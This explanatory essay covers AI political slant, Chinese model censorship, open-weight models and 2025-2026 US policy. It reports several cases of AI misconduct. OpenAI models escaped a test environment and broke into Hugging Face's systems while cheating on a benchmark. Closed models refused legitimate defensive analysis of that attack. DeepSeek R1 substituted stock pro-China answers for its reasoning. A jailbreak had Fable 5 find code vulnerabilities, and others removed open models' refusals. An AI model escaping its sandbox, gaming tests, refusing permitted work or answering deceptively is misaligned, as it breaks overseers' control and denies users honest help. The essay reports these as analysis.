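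The same standing instructions can introduce slant. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. xAI's models were among the 24 in the slant study, so Grok may not have differed much from its competitors on ordinary political questions that spring. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, written by one of that study's researchers, says that rival models could become a healthy contest of informed views or a media system that billionaires control. Grok fits both descriptions, because it gave users a chatbot that refuses less and gave one more owner the power to change what millions of people read.

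### What a download removes

Openness alone doesn't predict which models refuse. In the 2025 test by The Future of Free Speech, the three open-weight models answered an average of 76% of the prompts and the five closed ones 88%. The two Chinese models account for that gap, since the third open model, Meta's Llama 4, answered 95%. Mistral 3 Large, also open, had the highest score SpeechMap had recorded when it was released. But Llama 4 Maverick, though open, didn't treat all countries alike. In the Oversight Board's test, it refused no critical requests about the freer countries and 30% of those about the restrictive ones.

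Chinese models are the hardest test of open models as a remedy, because the state imposes the restrictions. Chinese law forbids AI services to generate content that harms national security and requires them to uphold "core socialist values". By November 2025, 611 services had completed the registration required before launch, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compared Chinese and other models on 145 political questions. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60% of the questions, and the Western models 0 to 3%.

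To test whether refusals reflected only general caution, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, kept a request the same and changed only the country. The Chinese models, including open-weight ones, refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Chinese internet censors have long had the same priority, because people's ability to organise threatens the state more than their complaints do.

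Some of this censorship happens outside the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, 240 queries in all. They read the traffic between the browser and the company's server to detect when a separate filter had blocked a query. Baidu's service blocked 186 of the queries at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Some blocks came after the model had produced nearly all of its answer. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model named Xi Jinping, and the service then replaced the answer with a content warning.

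A filter of this kind doesn't come with the downloaded model. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) tested models on company annual reports. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 20 questions through Moonshot's own service but answered all 20 through another company's. The questions were about revenue and cash flow, so the result may not hold for questions about Tiananmen Square.

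Other restrictions are in the weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek's R1 still suppressed political answers when they ran it privately, without any company filter. They collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 suppressed, after removing any that other companies' models judged harmful. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing, so a count of refusals would have missed nearly all of the suppression. These prompts don't measure how often R1 censors in general, because the researchers kept only those that triggered it. But DeepSeek's V3, also an open-weight model, suppressed only about 13% of them, so much of R1's censorship seems to come from choices DeepSeek made in training that particular model.

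### Did revised models restore the answers?

Independent groups have published altered versions of R1. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that some of these versions answered politically sensitive questions without refusing and largely kept their scores on standard tests. This is the clearest success for Andreessen's remedy.

A Chinese model's censorship may not carry over to another model trained on its answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American startup CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model answered that evidence showed "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China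 and a similar one that didn't mention it. The research covers only one pair of models, and CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells customised models to companies. Albergotti adds that if censorship is so easy to remove, other safeguards are too.

A developer who removes a model's refusal won't necessarily get a good answer, because Chinese state media may have shaped it. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature that found that Chinese state media in training data can shift a model's answers, and the effect may extend to models built outside China. Neither this study nor the other evidence Fortune discusses shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

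English-language tests may also make the repair look more complete than it is. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2025), found that Kimi K2 Thinking's Chinese-language answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points and its English answers with 7%, although the weights were identical. People who read only Chinese have the most to gain from an uncensored model, but they got the more censored answers in this case.

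### Who benefits from open weights?

Open models have become good enough for most work with text. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a sign that the gap had shrunk sharply, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In December the best open-weight models were still Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones. That delay matters to a company that needs the best available model for programming, but it hardly affects someone who wants a satirical poem about a king, because the models of 2024 could already write one.

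Audience size is a bigger limit. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026), and nearly all of them use a service whose rules OpenAI sets. Open models have no equally direct count of users. CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open-weight model, had at the same age. But downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because a company can download it once and serve it to a million people.

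Many people use open models that way without choosing to. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, as Albergotti notes, and drew criticism for it. The company that builds such a product sets the defaults, so customers still depend on its choices.

Public criticism changed the defaults more directly in two of the cases above. Google withdrew its image generator after users posted the pictures, and xAI rewrote Grok's instructions after a volunteer published a score. Each change affected everyone who used the product, including people who would never download a model.

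## What happened when the US government set rules for what AI says and who may use it?

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and to support "AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Andreessen read the passage aloud on a podcast that July in which he and Horowitz explained why they were backing Trump. He said they had gone over it with Trump at a three-hour dinner. Horowitz replied that it sounded like "a good plan", according to the transcript in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. He also said government should regulate AI once problems appear, just as nobody should outlaw cars because someone might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour.

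### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. On July 23, 2025, he signed one of his own, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be truth-seeking, meaning it puts accuracy first and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. It must also be ideologically neutral, so its developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

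New contracts must include both conditions. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. Vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions and test results, generally without handing over the weights.

The administration published its AI Action Plan the same day. The plan treats open models as valuable to startups, researchers and American influence abroad. Under the plan, developers decide whether to publish weights, and the government is to create a supportive environment for open models, partly by helping startups and academics get computing power. This is close to what a16z had been asking for.

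Defenders of the "woke AI" order can point out that the government is acting as a customer. An agency that buys a chatbot to explain benefits has good reason to want the explanation without political opinions, and the order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public. The order also addresses a problem that has been measured. Supporters of both parties saw a leftward slant in the Stanford and Dartmouth study. An instruction to be neutral reduced that slant, so compliance might take only a few lines of text.

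But the order itself isn't neutral. It singles out one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", as destructive, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts. A developer who wants federal contracts can see which mistakes will cause trouble. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, wrote there in *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* that the campaign against "woke" AI "sure sounds like a suppression of speech". He made the remark in passing, and the law is less clear. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may set terms for the work it funds but may not use the money to control what the recipient says elsewhere.

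The order's reach therefore depends on how vendors comply. A company can write special instructions for its federal customers, which does not affect other users, or retrain the one model that serves all its customers, in which case a condition of government purchasing changes what the public reads.

Andrew Bailey, the Missouri attorney general whose post Andreessen had linked to in 2023, put more direct pressure on public chatbots that summer. He wrote to AI companies whose chatbots had ranked Trump poorly among presidents and demanded all their documents on "suppressing" or obscuring material to produce a curated response. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes that this could cover nearly everything a company has written about training a model, and argues that under the First Amendment the ranking is none of the government's business.

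Missouri was also one of the two states that had sued over federal pressure on social media. Andreessen had predicted that officials would extend that pressure to AI, as Bailey did. But Andreessen had blamed a coastal elite for the pressure, while Bailey was a Republican defending the president Andreessen had endorsed.

### June 2026: two models disappear

The government next intervened in who could use a model. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful new models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations.

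On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so it turned the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, for this kind of purpose.

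Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity executive who read the report on the jailbreak, also called the order an overreaction, because defenders use exactly this kind of prompt. Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* adds that the report came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

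Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 companies got access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

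The government soon lifted both restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some access to Mythos 5 in late June and then withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. Anthropic reportedly agreed to work with the government on future releases and to tell it about malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Axios reported that by July 8 the administration had also lifted the limits on GPT-5.6, after government testing. Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's original AI policy, had called the arrangement an involuntary licensing system and predicted that the government would refuse every request for a broad release until it had a safety standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, but he was right to complain that nobody knew the requirements.

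None of this was AI censorship as Andreessen uses the term, because the government's stated concern was hacking and it didn't ask either company to change an opinion. But the directive supports his fear of gatekeepers. The government used one unpublished letter to remove a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and an official who wanted to punish a company for its chatbot's politics could use the same power.

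The shutdown also gave people a practical reason to want open weights, because neither the government nor the developer can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. The Chinese company Zhipu AI released its open-weights model GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the shutdown as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models, The Next Web reported.

### Did access matter more than policy?

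Masnick thinks the June restrictions showed what Andreessen and Horowitz really wanted. The two men had supported Trump partly because they thought Biden would hold back powerful models. Biden's order had required safety reports, but Trump's administration actually took models away. Masnick looked for a public sign that either man regretted supporting Trump and found none.

Masnick argues that they had wanted access to power all along. On the 2024 podcast they complained that Biden wouldn't meet them and that Gary Gensler, then head of the securities regulator, had ignored at least half a dozen requests. They spoke warmly of dinner with Trump and of knowing his family. Masnick also cites an interview in which the investor Jason Calacanis said Silicon Valley was angry at Biden because he "didn't return their calls".

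That interview is weak evidence about Andreessen. Calacanis was describing business people in general, and he said the view he was explaining wasn't his own. A meeting is also a normal way to influence policy, so wanting one doesn't prove indifference to the policy's content. Masnick's charge of a double standard is stronger. Andreessen's 2023 plan would let large AI companies build as fast as they like, and the June measures slowed two of them.

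Andreessen mocked the debate about AI regulation in a long post on X. Coinlive describes the post as satire, with one half attacking regulation and the other defending it, both in exaggerated language. Lines from either half are therefore poor evidence of his view of a particular order.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, first defended the Fable 5 shutdown, saying that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. By the end of June, after the request to OpenAI, he was warning that the country would abandon its "pro-innovation" strategy "at our peril", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported.

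### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, unveiled in mid-July, came close enough to the best American systems to alarm investors and officials. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. According to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder, senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. A month earlier, Lambert and Xu's *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) had warned that new AI rules might ban open source by accident or on purpose.

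On July 24 a16z joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies in signing *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights increase competition among model developers and in chips, cloud services and applications, because many companies can build on a model without paying to train one. They also argue that open weights give customers control, since an organisation can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one supplier. Finally, they argue that outsiders can test open models and fix their security flaws, while a few closed models would be "single points of failure".

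The letter's signatories don't mention censorship, refusals or political slant, although Casado had warned the Senate in 2023 about control of information. They describe the customer as an organisation that wants to lower its costs and own what it builds. This makes the letter easier for a chipmaker or a bank to support, but it leaves out Andreessen's original reason for worrying about who controls AI. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the signatories don't mention China or Moonshot either.

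Commercial interest explains many of the signatures. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and a16z's startups benefit from free models. But OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, also signed within days. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped it with Anthropic two days before the letter appeared. Anthropic was then the best-known company that hadn't signed.

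### Weights that nobody can recall

The main argument against open weights is that criminals can use them too. A developer who publishes weights can no longer watch for suspicious requests, ban an account or repair a safeguard that someone has defeated. A user can train the model to stop refusing to help with cyberattacks, just as others trained R1 to stop refusing to discuss Chinese politics, and can then share the result. If testers later discover that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

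In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, the one risk on his list that he considers real. He thinks it is too late to stop AI from spreading, and that trying would require totalitarian control over computers. He would instead enforce existing laws against hacking, theft and terrorism, and use AI for defence. Better systems could help people find security flaws, detect fakes and develop protection against diseases.

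His answer works well for ordinary fraud, which police can investigate afterwards and banks can learn to block. It works less well for an attack that kills many people, because punishment comes too late. It also depends on whether defenders can act as quickly as attackers.

The signatories of the July letter make a similar case. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models. They also note that closed models can be stolen, and they want protections based on demonstrated harms.

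A security breach that month supported both sides. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because of their security rules, so the company used open models that it could run itself, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported. One of them, GLM-5.2, reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The refusals blocked legitimate defensive work, but the attack showed what an open model of similar ability could do without safeguards.

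Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the letter in a statement on Anthropic's website on July 27. He said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little against terrorists or hackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, but would protect American AI companies from competition. On that last point he agrees with Andreessen's warning about Bootleggers.

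Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejects the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, his main example, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He admits that effective testing would have to be global and would need China's agreement, but he thinks China has its own reasons to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks.

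Applying the same test to open and closed models could still keep the most capable open models off the market. If a closed model fails, its owner can add a filter or monitor users more closely. The developer of an open model can't rely on either measure, and so might have to leave a dangerous one unpublished. Amodei mentions research that may make open models safer, and says testing should be used to determine whether they pose a greater risk.

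In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) argues that the company wants to ban everything that makes those models good. Among other things, he criticizes the campaign against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called distillation theft and threatened sanctions, and Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Masnick replies that distillation is a form of learning, much like the American companies' own learning from other people's writing. He adds that Anthropic had built a library of pirated books, for which it later paid a large settlement.

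This is a good reply to Bessent's talk of theft, but it doesn't answer Amodei's main concern. Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese developers work around limits on their chip supply and get within months of the best American models, which he thinks could help an authoritarian state gain military power. Someone can accept Masnick's view of copyright and still worry about that. The July signatories distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models, and Amodei endorses their call for targeted remedies.

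Scott Alexander is neutral on open weights even though he worries about AI catastrophe. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he says that only an open model can truly belong to its user, and compares the choice to one between being free yeomen and "corporate serfs". He doubts that open weights will last, because nobody can permanently prevent their misuse. But he would rather wait for evidence than spend political effort on an early ban that he expects to fail.

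Alexander's reasoning depends on warning signs. He expects criminals with open models to cause expensive hacks before they can cause a collapse, and he expects governments to overreact to those hacks. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorist attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first and provoke a ban. He concedes that this warning may never come, because such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly. He favours acting in advance to prevent a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

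A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but people would keep the weights they already had. Alexander's plan is therefore safe only if the models available by then are not yet capable of the worst attacks. Someone who expects models' biological capability to improve suddenly has good reason to reject the plan.

### From a threatened ban to disclosure

After the technology companies protested, the administration backed away from the harshest options. In August it completed its framework for early government access to powerful models, which the White House did not plan to publish. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. That wording protects existing downloads but leaves open how much influence the government will have before a release. In October,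 *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described the system as de facto licensing and noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Pressure to slow development has also come from inside the AI companies. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 employees among the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", a July 28 letter asking the government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Accelerationists could call the signatories Bootleggers, because a slowdown might protect the leading companies from newcomers. But it would also delay those companies' own products.

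By mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach that combines limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors.

In November officials were considering making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The rule would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that, according to three people who spoke to Reuters, the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support. The rule would put political pressure on a company's choice of model. It would also let customers know whose model they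 were talking to, which they often have no way of finding out.
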